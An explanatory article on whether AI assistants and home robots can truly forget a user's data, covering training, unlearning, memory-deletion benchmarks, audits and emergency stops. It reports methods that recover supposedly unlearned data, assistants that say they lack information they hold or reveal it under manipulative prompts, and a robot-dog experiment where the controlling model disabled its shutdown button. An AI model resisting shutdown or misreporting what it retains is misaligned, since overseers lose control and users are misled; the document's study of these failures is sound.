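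Some robot makers want data from homes to train their own models. 1X, which makes the humanoid home robot NEO, uses data from real household tasks to improve the robot and lets owners opt out, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X would ask people who pre-ordered a NEO to let human operators look into their homes through the robot's cameras so the company could collect training data.

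Opting out doesn't undo earlier training. Suppose the householder mentions the alarm code, 4417, to Claude on Monday, Anthropic starts a training run that includes the chat on Wednesday, and she opts out on Thursday. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, her data stays in the run already under way and in any model already trained, but Anthropic stops using her stored chats in later runs. It also leaves deleted chats out of future training, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). OpenAI and Microsoft promise only to exclude new conversations, so opting out on Thursday wouldn't by itself keep Monday's chat out of later training.

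A user who has opted out of training in ChatGPT can also undo that choice by accident. If she gives a thumbs-up to the reply "I have noted 4417", OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

Companies remove some personal information from chats before using them. Anthropic, for example, separates chats from the user's ID. But a four-digit number may remain in the text, since a filter for phone and card numbers could easily miss it.

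### How a rare string gets into the weights

During training, the model predicts each next token in a text, and the training program changes the weights to make the correct token more likely:

ℓ(w) = −log p(next token | earlier text; w)

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w)

Here w stands for the weights and p for the probability the model gives to the correct token. The error ℓ is large when p is small. The gradient ∇ℓ shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and η sets the step size.

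If a model initially considers all four-digit codes equally likely, 4417 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and an error of about 9.2, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 90%, the error is about 0.1. A single training step usually achieves only a small part of that reduction. Thousands of other sentences reinforce what the model learns about a common phrase, but nothing else in the data helps to predict this household's code, and later steps on other texts can wipe out the small change. If the same sentence appears repeatedly, the changes build up faster than they fade.

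Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured this effect in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned, or further trained, four small open models on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers. Each address or number appeared between one and 50 times in the data, and each model went through all the data three times. The researchers then gave each model the text that had preceded an address or number and checked whether its reply contained that address or number.

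| Appearances in the data | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Each frequency had used different strings, so the researchers also tested Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 strings at every frequency. The model reproduced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

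A string that appears only once in the training data can sometimes be recovered. In another part of the study, Noor and colleagues used training settings chosen for each model's performance on ordinary tasks. Gemma-3-1B then revealed 29.8% of these strings, with large differences between runs. The test also made recovery fairly easy, because the training had taught the models to fill in missing private details and the questioner knew the exact wording before each one, whereas a burglar would have to guess how the householder had phrased her sentence.

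The original training of a language model uses far more text, so any one sentence has less effect. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with one or eight billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted invented biographies up to 256 times. With 16 copies in the smaller collection of text, the larger model could pick out a person's missing details with nearly 100% accuracy if the questioner already knew most of the biography. The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less from the same number of copies. The finished model did not retain text inserted only in the first quarter of training, but text inserted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout.

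Some researchers think this risk gets too much attention. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy of language models, argues that word-for-word reproduction of text poses no significant risk if the text appeared fewer than four times in the original training data. A short code may be even safer, because leakage tended to increase with length when *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested secrets of 1, 8 and 32 tokens.

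A single conversation can still supply many copies. The robot's software resends the conversation at every turn, so if a company turned each logged request into a training example, a 20-turn conversation could put 4417 into the data 20 times. Noor and colleagues recovered between 6% and 95% of the strings repeated that often. Companies can prevent this repetition by removing duplicates. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that one study found this cut memorised output about tenfold.

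They can also use differentially private training, which limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to each step. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts on models trained this way. But Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on a test of logical inference fell from 79% to 47%, and Gemma-2-2B's from 87% to 74%. The company also has to use the method from the start, so the method can't help with a model that has already memorised the code.

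### Retraining and restoring a checkpoint

The surest method is to delete the conversation from the training data and train a new model from scratch. The conversation then has no effect on the new weights, provided the company also removes copies of it and any training text the old model wrote.

Retraining without the conversation also requires the most computation of any remedy. By a common estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training a model with eight billion weights on 500 billion tokens, the largest combination in *Hubble*, therefore takes 6 × 8×10⁹ × 5×10¹¹ = 2.4×10²² operations. An Nvidia A100 accelerator running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 53,000 hours, and 64 of them would need 35 days. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many. No company could retrain for every deletion request, but a company could leave out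 all the conversations deleted since its last model when it trains the next one.

Even after an exact removal, a model may still be able to produce the text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, researchers removed 1,000 sequences from a model's training data, but the model could still reproduce a significant number of them word for word. Predictable wording or near-copies elsewhere in the data could explain this. A random code such as 4417 isn't predictable, but any model can still produce it by chance.

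Restoring an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, is quicker than full retraining. If a company updates its model every month and the conversation was included in the March update, in June it can return to February's checkpoint, which predates the conversation. This also removes everything else the model learned from March to June. The company can repeat those four updates without the conversation, which gives the same assurance as full retraining with less computation. Yao and colleagues' selective replay for a running agent uses the same principle.

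The checkpoint must predate the code's first appearance in the training data, and the company must delete the later checkpoints. Otherwise an engineer who restores the May checkpoint to fix an unrelated fault will bring the code back. The company also can't recall downloaded copies of a model it has published, and a robot that never goes online will keep its old weights.

### Training in separate parts

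A company can also plan for deletion before it trains. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The company divides its data into equal parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, for example by a vote. With 20 parts, Monday's conversation can affect only one model. To delete the conversation, the company retrains that model without it, which repeats at most about 5% of the training.

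Slicing further reduces the amount of retraining. The company trains each model on its data in stages and saves a checkpoint before each stage. If the conversation was added in the last of ten stages, the company restores the checkpoint saved before that stage and repeats only that stage, without the conversation.

The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If k deleted conversations are spread at random over 20 parts, the expected number of parts to retrain is:

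20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

One deletion request requires retraining 1 part, ten require about 8, and 60 require about 19, which is almost a full retraining. If a householder mentioned her code on several days, deleting those conversations could require retraining several parts, so a company would do better to keep all of one customer's conversations in the same part.

SISA is a poor fit for large language models. Each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of the data and is likely to be weaker, and the company has to run all of them for every reply. A more practical version for a robot maker would keep customers' conversations out of the main model and use them only to train adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, with a separate adapter for each group of customers. Deleting an adapter would then remove everything the model learned from that group. Noor and colleagues used adapters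 of this kind, called LoRA.

### Adjusting the existing weights

Approximate unlearning skips the retraining and changes the finished weights until the model behaves as if the data had never been there. One standard method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), does this by making the following quantity as small as possible:

L(w) = mean over F of ‖h(x; w) − c·u‖² + α × mean over R of ‖h(x; w) − h(x; w₀)‖²

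F is the forget set, here the text with the alarm code, and R is the retain set, a sample of text on which the model should still work normally. h is the list of numbers the model calculates at a chosen middle layer when it processes a text x. w stands for the model's current weights, and w₀ for its weights before unlearning began.

The first term measures how far the model's intermediate results for the forget set are from c·u, a random direction u multiplied by a fixed size c. Reducing this term replaces useful intermediate results with meaningless ones, so the later layers receive little information for completing "the alarm code is". The second term penalises any change in how the model handles the retain set, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

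RMU works on the model's intermediate results for particular texts, and its formula doesn't measure whether someone could still recover the code from the weights. The company also needs the text of the conversation, or something very similar, to build the forget set. If the householder has already had every transcript erased, the company may have no text left to use.

Wei and colleagues tested RMU and two other methods on their largest model. They took personal details and book passages that had each appeared 256 times in training, used each method to remove half of them, and checked whether the model retained the other half. No method matched the ideal result, a model that behaves as if it had never seen the removed half and is otherwise unchanged. All three weakened the model's memory of the selected texts, but also of similar texts it was supposed to keep. SatImp came closest but was still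 imprecise. If a company used such a method to remove one household's alarm code, the model could also lose other facts of the same kind.

### Removed or only suppressed

Those tests measured how the model answers questions. Other researchers have changed the model after unlearning to see whether the information comes back.

One such change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. It is particularly relevant to robots because it shrinks an eight-billion-weight model from about 16 gigabytes to four. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions after unlearning and again after compression. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, which rose to 83% after compression to four bits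 per weight.

Rounding explains the result. Unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities tend to change each weight only slightly. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression then rounds it to the nearest tenth, the weight becomes 0.5, just as it would have without unlearning. A maker that used unlearning to remove the code from a model on its servers, then compressed the model for its robots, could restore the code without noticing.

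Further training can also reverse unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) simulated an attacker who has some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove and trains the model on them again. They then tested the model on other facts it was supposed to have lost, which nobody could work out from the first group. For information from the original training, accuracy on this second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The additional training didn't include these facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

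In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate another that had never received the unwanted information. Even with this ideal example to imitate, the model regained the unwanted abilities after a few steps of further training.

Supporters of approximate unlearning can reply that most people can't change a model's weights. Someone who chats with a model on a company's servers can only ask it questions, so suppressing the conversation may protect the householder well enough if the company tests the suppression with many different questions. The argument is weaker when the model runs inside the robot, since a thief or a later owner may be able to copy the weights and train them further.

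Unlearning methods can also improve. Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger changes to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge, so that the changes would survive rounding. Lee and colleagues removed the knowledge more thoroughly by adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model and training the copy on the unlearned model's outputs. The copy learned the desired behaviour but not the hidden knowledge. At the method's strongest setting, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and needed 60% to 80% of the computation. A company that needs that much computation may prefer to retrain from scratch and get an exact result. These tests used synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, not alarm codes in a commercial assistant.

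### Models that change while in use

So far, the weights have stayed the same between training runs. A system that learns continuously would instead take a training step after each experience:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇ℓ(wₜ; xₜ)

If the robot updates its weights using a sentence from the householder, clearing the conversation, the notes and the context window would still leave part of what it learned from her in those weights.

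The maker also could not simply subtract Monday's change later. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it receives. On Monday it receives 4 and moves to 2. On Tuesday it receives 0 and moves to 1. Subtracting Monday's change of 2 gives −1, but a model that had received only Tuesday's number would still be at 0. Tuesday's change depended on the weight Monday's training had produced, so an exact deletion has to repeat all the training from Monday onwards without the deleted data.

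The maker of such a robot would need to keep a copy of the factory weights and restore it during a reset. The reset would erase the code and anything else the robot had learned in its owner's home, such as how to open a sticking door. Regular checkpoints would let her restore the robot to its state last Sunday instead of the day she bought it, but each checkpoint would be another file that might contain private information.

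No general assistant or home robot on sale is known to update the weights of its main language model during a conversation. Anthropic's rules, for example, distinguish between stored chats and the training runs that later use them. In a press release published by AAP as *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, 1X says its NEO robot collects its own data and promises robots that "learn continuously from experience". A robot can supply data for the company's next model without changing its own weights during use, so an owner would have to ask 1X where training takes place.

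Some narrower products come closer. Certain phone keyboards train a small word-prediction model on the phone itself. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes a faster version of company-side training at Cursor, a programming assistant. Cursor released a new version of its code-suggestion model, collected users' reactions and used them for the next training step. Each round of release and collection took one and a half to two hours. At that pace, Cursor could have trained several new versions before a user changed her mind the next morning.

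## Checking that the conversation is gone

Suppose the householder deletes Monday's conversation and the notes, then asks the robot for her alarm code. If it answers 4417, a copy still exists somewhere. If it answers "I have forgotten that", she has learned very little, because a language model can produce that sentence even when nothing has been deleted.

### Why the robot's answer is weak evidence

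Replying and deleting are separate operations, so a model can answer "Done" without changing the stored note, or delete the note without saying so. *LEDGER* (2026), a study of agent memory, tested a set-up of the memory system mem0 that could delete a record only if the request included the record's identifier. A request that only described the fact removed nothing through the delete command, although mem0's ordinary updating could still change the record.

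A model can also withhold information that it still has. Xie and colleagues found this using BEMULA, their benchmark (a standard set of tests) for deletion requests. In one set-up, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no separate memory and received the whole conversation as text, including the user's requests to forget certain facts. It failed 81 of 150 questions about facts the user had not asked it to forget. In 66 of those failures, it answered "I don't have that information", even though the information was in the text.

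Sometimes the model can't answer because the memory search missed a record that is still stored. If the search misses the note "alarm code: 4417", the householder doesn't get the code, but a differently worded question or an improved search may find it later.

### Native and residual recovery

*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to separate these cases. Native recovery is the share of deleted facts that an assistant can still report using its own memory search. Residual recovery is the share that can still be worked out from the records left in the store, which the researchers test by bypassing the search and giving the same model every surviving record connected with the fact.

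The difference matters most for facts that someone can deduce from other messages. Suppose the householder tells the robot that the house will be empty for the first two weeks of August, then deletes that message. In other messages she has booked the cat into a cattery from the 1st to the 14th, ordered an airport taxi for the whole family and asked how to pause the newspaper. She doesn't mention in these messages that the house will be empty, but it is obvious from reading them together.

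The MemCut benchmark contains 456 invented secrets of this kind, in 15 conversations that average 2,893 messages over one to three months. Besides the explicit statement, each secret has about eight supporting messages, usually in different sessions. The researchers listed the smallest combinations of messages from which each secret can be inferred, about 16 per secret. Proper deletion must remove the explicit statement and at least one message from every combination. On average, removing three well-chosen supporting messages is enough to break every combination, and no secret needs more than five removed.

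The researchers test each secret with a four-option question that the model may decline to answer. The model must choose correctly with the options in two different orders. In these checks, Qwen3.8-Flash recovered none of the secrets when given either no conversation or only the single best supporting message. When given all the supporting messages, it recovered 96% to 99%.

The team then tried its own deletion methods on five memory designs. The simplest method removed the explicit statement and everything the system had derived from it. A guided method also used the system's search to find 20 related messages, and a language model chose ten of them to delete. The ranges below cover four language models.

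| Memory design | Native recovery before deletion | Native, statement deleted | Residual, statement deleted | Native, ten more messages deleted | Residual, ten more messages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, searched by message | 91–95% | 57–60% | 96–99% | 7–11% | 41–46% |
| Original text, searched by session | 48–70% | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank: original text and daily summaries | 89–91% | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
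| Nemori: rewritten narratives | 89–96% | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
| LightMem: merged summaries without the original text | 82–89% | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

Deleting the explicit statement of a secret made the assistants appear to have lost much more information than they had. With the message-by-message search, native recovery fell by more than 30 points, but almost every secret could still be worked out. Across all five designs, residual recovery was 85% to 99% after the statement was deleted, and 39% to 76% after the guided deletion.

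The gap between the two measures shows how much a user would miss by only asking questions:

hidden share = (residual recovery − native recovery) / residual recovery

With the message-by-message search and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the residual after guided deletion was 44.3% and native recovery was 10.3%. The hidden share, meaning the part of the residual that native recovery missed, was therefore 34.0/44.3, or about 77%, compared with 5% before any deletion. The cleanup and the later question use the same search, so a message that is hard to find can be left undeleted and then be missing from the answer.

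In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. The secret can be worked out from four links: the hiring, the firm's ownership, the marriage and the finance chief's identity. Two messages support each link, and the model has to delete both to break it. When the search suggested 20 messages, only two were supporting messages, and they belonged to different links. The model deleted both, but each of those links still had its other message, so all four links held. With 50 suggestions, the model deleted both messages about the marriage, and the secret could no longer be worked out.

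Zhang and colleagues tested their own deletion methods, not those of commercial products. They designed every secret to have a trail, so their figures don't measure how often real conversations contain such a trail. Residual recovery also assumes that someone has already gathered the right records, but a thief with three years of conversation would have to gather them alone.

### Why BEMULA needs a control version

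A system that never stored a fact can appear to have forgotten it. Xie and colleagues therefore prepared two versions of each of their 50 dialogues. In one, the user asks the assistant to forget something. The control version is identical except that small talk of similar length replaces the request. The system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can recall that fact in the control version.

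LangMem, one of the memory systems, recalled only 21.9% of the target facts in the control version when it ran on the model Qwen3-32B. Without the control for comparison, most of its failures to remember would have counted as successful deletions.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, most of them with three different language models, on the dialogues, which contain 135 requests to forget. No system passed more than two of the requests (1.5%) from end to end, and most passed none.

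A request fails if even one answer is wrong. Each request has about 12 questions of its own, plus three about facts the user wants to keep. A system that answered each of these 15 questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 3.5% of requests (0.8¹⁵). The 1.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that 98.5% of the facts were still easy to retrieve.

But the scores for individual questions were also poor. The best memory system earned credit for forgetting on 40.6% of direct questions and resisted only 35.7% of attempts to extract the information in other ways. Even simple attempts could succeed. With GPT-5.6-Luna, mem0 resisted only 2.4% of indirect questions.

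Replacing a fact can make the old one seem deleted when it isn't. If the householder says "Forget my old code, it's 0000 now", the robot may answer 0000 from then on but still have 4417 stored. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but none resisted more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract the old one.

The researchers made all these requests in conversation and never used a delete button. They had to switch on LangMem's function for removing notes, because it is off by default. The results are a good reason not to rely on saying "forget that", but they don't measure how well a product's deletion menu works.

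### Whether deleted information comes back

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had received a secret code in a message that was later deleted with agents that had never received the code. In the main test, the software copied the code into a summary before deleting the message, and the researchers deliberately left the summary in place. They used small open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B.

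One direct question recovered the code in 68% of cases in one set of 200 and in 64% of cases in another. Agents that had never received the code never produced it in the matching cases, so guessing can't explain the result.

The researchers also checked whether the code would return in a later session. They took 76 cases in which an agent had revealed the code under questioning, opened a new session without the text of that questioning, and asked again. The agent revealed the code in 64 cases when it had saved nothing new, and in all 76 when it had been free to save its recovered answer. In a second set of 75 cases, the number rose from 58 to 69. Two other models showed no consistent increase. A test can therefore put deleted information back into memory, so an owner should delete the test conversations as well.

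Models can rebuild a code even when no single record contains all of it. In another test, the memory held the code's three parts in separate records, along with the rule for combining them, and the models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. The householder's robot could do the same if one note defined the alarm code as the house number followed by the day of her birthday, and other notes listed those as 44 and 17. When the memory lacked one part, the models never produced the whole code, but they often revealed the other parts.

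Saleh and colleagues reduced recovery to zero by removing or rebuilding every summary that depended on the deleted message. They could do this because their software had a complete record of which summaries came from which messages.

### What an audit of commercial assistants found

An owner can't inspect the data a commercial assistant has stored, but she can test what it remembers by asking it questions. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, including health, money and family matters, and mentioned these details in ordinary conversations.

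The lists of saved memories left out much of what the assistants had kept. After the researchers deleted the chat history but left the memory on, ChatGPT's list showed 39.8% of the details. The list and ChatGPT's answers to the researchers' questions together revealed 80.7%. Gemini's and Copilot's lists showed none of the details, although both assistants could answer questions about some of them.

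The researchers then deleted the history and the memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five assistants still disclosed deleted details. Averaged across the tests, these details appeared in 17.8% of ChatGPT's replies, 15.4% of Replika's, 10.4% of Copilot's, 3.7% of Gemini's and 2.1% of Claude's.

These percentages are less certain than they look. The main results don't include a comparison with accounts that were never given the details, so it's unclear how many correct answers were guesses. An assistant could easily guess that someone lives with a partner, but not a rare surname. The study also covered only free accounts. Copilot's result on direct questions fell from 23.8% to 1.9% when the researchers supplied the details in a different way.

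What an assistant revealed also depended on how it was asked. Before the full deletion, Copilot denied having a user's birth date when asked directly, then revealed it in response to a more manipulative prompt. Jarin and colleagues also found that giving an assistant a task sometimes brought out health details that direct questions had missed.

### A test with an invented fact

The householder can run a small version of these experiments at home. She should use a harmless invented fact, because testing with the real code, 4417, would create new copies of it. The fact should also be hard to guess. If it includes a random four-digit number, there is only about a 0.2% chance that any of 20 independent guesses will be right.

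1. Invent two facts and write them on paper. One could be that a great-aunt's tortoise had the name Orvendale and weighed 2,863 grams, and the other that her parrot had the name Tessamine. The householder will delete the tortoise and keep the parrot.

2. Tell the robot each fact in a separate conversation and ask it to remember them. If the app shows a transcript, check that the speech recogniser spelled the names correctly.

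3. Wait a day or two, so that any background process has time to write its notes. Then ask about each animal in its own new session. If the robot can't recall the tortoise, the test has to stop here, because a later failure to answer would prove nothing.

4. Delete the tortoise in the same way as Monday's conversation, using the product's own controls. The session that confirmed the recall now contains the name too, so delete that as well.

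5. Wait at least 48 hours, or longer if the company gives a longer deletion period. In a fresh session, ask for the tortoise's name and weight without mentioning either. Then ask about the parrot in another session. If the robot has lost that as well, it may have deleted too much or stopped using its memory altogether.

6. Ask indirectly, with a new session for each attempt. For example, ask for a short poem about the great-aunt's pets, or a form with the tortoise's weight filled in. Leave questions such as "Was it Orvendale?" until the end, because they put the name back into the conversation. Read each reply in full. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, the scoring program found no codes from two models, but about three-quarters of one set of replies contained the code in a place it hadn't checked.

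7. Restart the robot and ask again, then repeat the question a few weeks later. The restart can reveal a saved copy that the software reloads or downloads from a server, and the later check can reveal a note that a background process has written since.

8. Delete the test sessions. Once the retention period has passed, request a copy of the data that the company holds and search it for both names, the weight and the word "tortoise".

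If the robot produces "Orvendale" after the deletion and nobody has repeated the name to it, a copy or a derived note has survived. If it doesn't produce the name, that is much weaker evidence that the conversation is gone. Asking the same question 50 times adds little, because the same search will probably miss the same record every time. In AfterDeleteBench, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came from the first question and none came after the second. Asking a different type of question is more useful.

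A clean result also applies only to copies made and deleted in the same way. For instance, the company may have selected Monday's conversation for human review but not the one about the tortoise. The copy of her data may not settle this either, since it may leave out backups and records the company has separated from her account.

### Forensic checks, audits and deletion receipts

Some copies are beyond the reach of any question or menu, and finding them requires access to the hardware or the company's systems.

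| What needs checking | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted text in the robot's flash memory | A forensic examiner | Read the storage chip directly |
| Summaries, search indexes and logs on servers | An auditor with access to the raw files, or the company | Search the files themselves, not only the results the app displays |
| Backups | The company, or an auditor it admits | Check expiry dates and restore a sample backup |
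| Training data and model weights | The company, or an auditor it admits | Search the training files and test the model |

In the European Union, a data protection authority can audit a company and demand access to its data, premises and equipment. The householder can't order an audit, but she can complain to the authority and include the results of her test.

An auditor with full access still has to decide what the system should look like after the deletion. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) made two comparisons on a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 model. His system recorded which stored numbers belonged to each exchange, so it could exclude that exchange's numbers on request and recalculate how the model used the rest.

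The edited memory matched an independent recalculation almost exactly, which confirmed that the deletion had worked as designed. But it didn't match a memory built from the same conversation without the deleted exchange. As in Yao and colleagues' test with the key-value cache, the remaining numbers still reflected the deleted text, and an attacker could tell some edited memories from ones that had never held the record. Although this was a small study by one company researcher, it shows how an auditor could correctly certify that a deletion had succeeded while traces of the conversation remained.

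A company could also issue a deletion receipt, a record of what it deleted and when. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may do, describes a log that could support such receipts. Each entry includes a hash, a short value calculated from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the deletion. The hashes are calculated from a fingerprint of the content instead of the encrypted text, so the chain remains valid after the text is deleted.

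Someone with enough access could rewrite the whole log and recalculate every hash. This can be detected only if the operator has stored the latest hash somewhere outside its own control, such as a public log that accepts only additions. A plain hash also doesn't protect a short secret. If a receipt contained a plain hash of the alarm code alone, anyone could hash all 10,000 possible codes and find the match.

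A valid receipt shows that the company recorded a deletion, but it can't prove that every copy is gone. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, a dishonest provider can secretly keep data and still pass a check meant to verify its deletion. An honest company can also miss a file that an employee exported for debugging, or a copy that someone stole before the deletion.

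No test can rule out a copy that nobody knows about, but the householder can get the company's written answer to her erasure request. If 4417 later turns up in a system that the company said it had cleared, she can give the authority the answer and the evidence against it.

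## Stopping a moving robot and a running AI agent

The householder can spend weeks getting Monday's conversation erased, but she has only a second or two to stop her robot if it is walking towards the top of the stairs with a full laundry basket. She needs an emergency stop, a control that halts a machine independently of its normal program. Pressing it deletes nothing, so the alarm code, 4417, stays wherever it was. It also may not halt everything the robot has started, because some of the work may be running on a company's servers.

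### Cutting the power or braking first

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A Category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the machine in a controlled way, then cuts the power once it has stopped. A Category 2 stop brakes the machine in the same way but leaves the power on, so the motors can hold it in position. An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1, because motors that still have power could start moving again.

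Cutting the power is usually safe for a factory arm bolted to the floor. Many arms have brakes that a spring closes and an electric current holds open, so the joints lock when the current stops. But a legged robot may need its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power could make it fall.

| Robot | Category 0: cut power at once | Category 1: brake, then cut power | Category 2: brake and keep power |
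|---|---|---|---|
| Bolted-down arm | Stops abruptly as its brakes close, and may drop what it is holding | Slows along its path, then its brakes hold it | Holds its position and can resume quickly, but a fault could still move it |
| Four-legged robot | Sinks or falls, and may slide on a slope | Stops walking, lies down and then loses power | Stands still for as long as its balance control works |
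| Humanoid | Is likely to fall | Stops walking, kneels or sits, and then loses power | Stands and balances, but a hard push or a flat battery can still bring it down |

A braking machine still travels some distance. If it moves at speed v, takes time t to react and then slows at a constant rate a, that distance is:

d = vt + v²/2a

Suppose a robot walks at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 0.30 metres while reacting and 0.56 metres while braking, so it needs about 0.9 metres to stop. At twice the speed, it needs about 2.9 metres.

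### Two emergency buttons on one robot

In its *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the South Korean company Rainbow Robotics tells users of its four-legged RBQ robot to allow for a stopping distance of up to about one metre on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors.

The RBQ has two emergency controls. The push button on its rear puts all the joints into "High Damping". The legs then resist outside forces, but the robot no longer accepts commands to move them, and it may settle to the floor. The emergency button in the app cuts the power to all the motors, as in a Category 0 stop.

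The legs don't lock when the power goes off. On stairs, a slope or a slippery floor, the robot can slide, roll or keep moving under its own momentum. Rainbow Robotics advises people to check the floor and the robot's posture before approaching, and to do so only from a safe direction. If the householder's robot behaved like this, stopping it at the top of the stairs could send it down them, so she would first want to check that nobody was below.

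After stopping the robot with the push button, the user turns the button clockwise to release it, restores the robot's standing posture and fixes the cause of the stop before operating it again. Rainbow Robotics says the button is only for real emergencies and warns that repeated unnecessary use can add risk, because the robot may lose its controlled stability.

### Why a humanoid may fall

In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that cutting power to a walking humanoid of about 150 pounds (68 kilograms) could cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Without power, the robot can't catch itself or lower itself in a controlled way.

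As a rough guide to the danger, a stiff rod 1.7 metres long that starts 5° from upright hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds. Its upper end lands at about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A humanoid with limp joints would crumple and land differently, but a person beside it would have little time to move away.

Existing rules for industrial robots, such as ISO 10218, were written mainly for fixed arms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is now drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. ISO lists the standard as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee has begun consulting on the text. A wider enquiry and an approval stage normally follow before publication.

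The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. Household robots fall under other standards, such as ISO 13482, so the finished standard wouldn't apply to the robot on the householder's stairs.

Bivans wants robots to slow down, change route or pause before resorting to a full stop. He is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, a robot safety company, and belongs to the American expert group that advises ISO, so he has relevant expertise and a commercial interest. His proposal would prevent many unnecessary falls. But it requires software that judges the robot's surroundings correctly, and engineers can't test such software nearly as thoroughly as they can test a switch.

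### A stop circuit outside the software

If the householder shouts "stop", the command has to pass through the microphone, the speech recogniser, the language model and the movement program before it reaches the motors. If any of these has failed or misinterpreted the command, the robot keeps walking, and the same fault may be why she shouted.

A well-designed emergency stop bypasses these programs and acts on the motors through a separate circuit. The machine can run only while current flows through closed contacts, and pressing the button opens them. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so it stops the machine instead of disabling the button.

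Safety circuits often have two channels, either of which can stop the machine. If each channel fails once in 1,000 presses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. That calculation does not hold if both signals pass through the same processor, because one software fault could disable both.

A stop button on a phone needs a working phone, a wireless link and a program on the robot to receive the stop signal. It can still fail safely if the phone sends the robot a regular signal, known as a heartbeat, and the robot stops when a heartbeat doesn't arrive.

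The robot's software should also be unable to alter the stop circuit. In an experiment with a robot dog, the language model controlling the robot could edit the code behind the shutdown button, and it sometimes disabled the button. A relay on the motors' power supply has no code for a model to edit.

A humanoid may fall if a relay cuts its power at once, so it needs a more elaborate stop. A separate safety controller could signal the main software to make the robot kneel, then cut the power after two seconds even if it has not knelt. Industrial motor drives already offer such timed stops. The robot could still hit someone during those two seconds, and the designer has to weigh that risk against the danger of an immediate fall.

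### Finding every part of a running agent

Suppose the robot's assistant is an agent running on the maker's servers, and the householder has asked it to get the house ready for the night. It has started one sub-agent to check the cameras and another to order groceries. It has also scheduled a command that will enter 4417 into the alarm system at eleven. At half past ten, the householder presses the robot's emergency stop. The robot halts, but the alarm command still goes out at eleven.

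To stop such an agent, the operator has to stop each part separately. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers and there is "no single plug to pull".

| Part of the agent's work | Why it can continue | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The main process | Server software may restart it automatically | Turn off the automatic restart, then end the process |
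| Copies and sub-agents | They run as separate processes, perhaps on other machines | Block new ones, then find and end those already running |
| Scheduled jobs | A separate timer service holds them | Cancel them in that service |
| Access credentials | Passwords and tokens work for any program that has them | Revoke them and close open sessions |
| Actions already sent | Another company's system has accepted them | Cancel or reverse them, if that system allows it |

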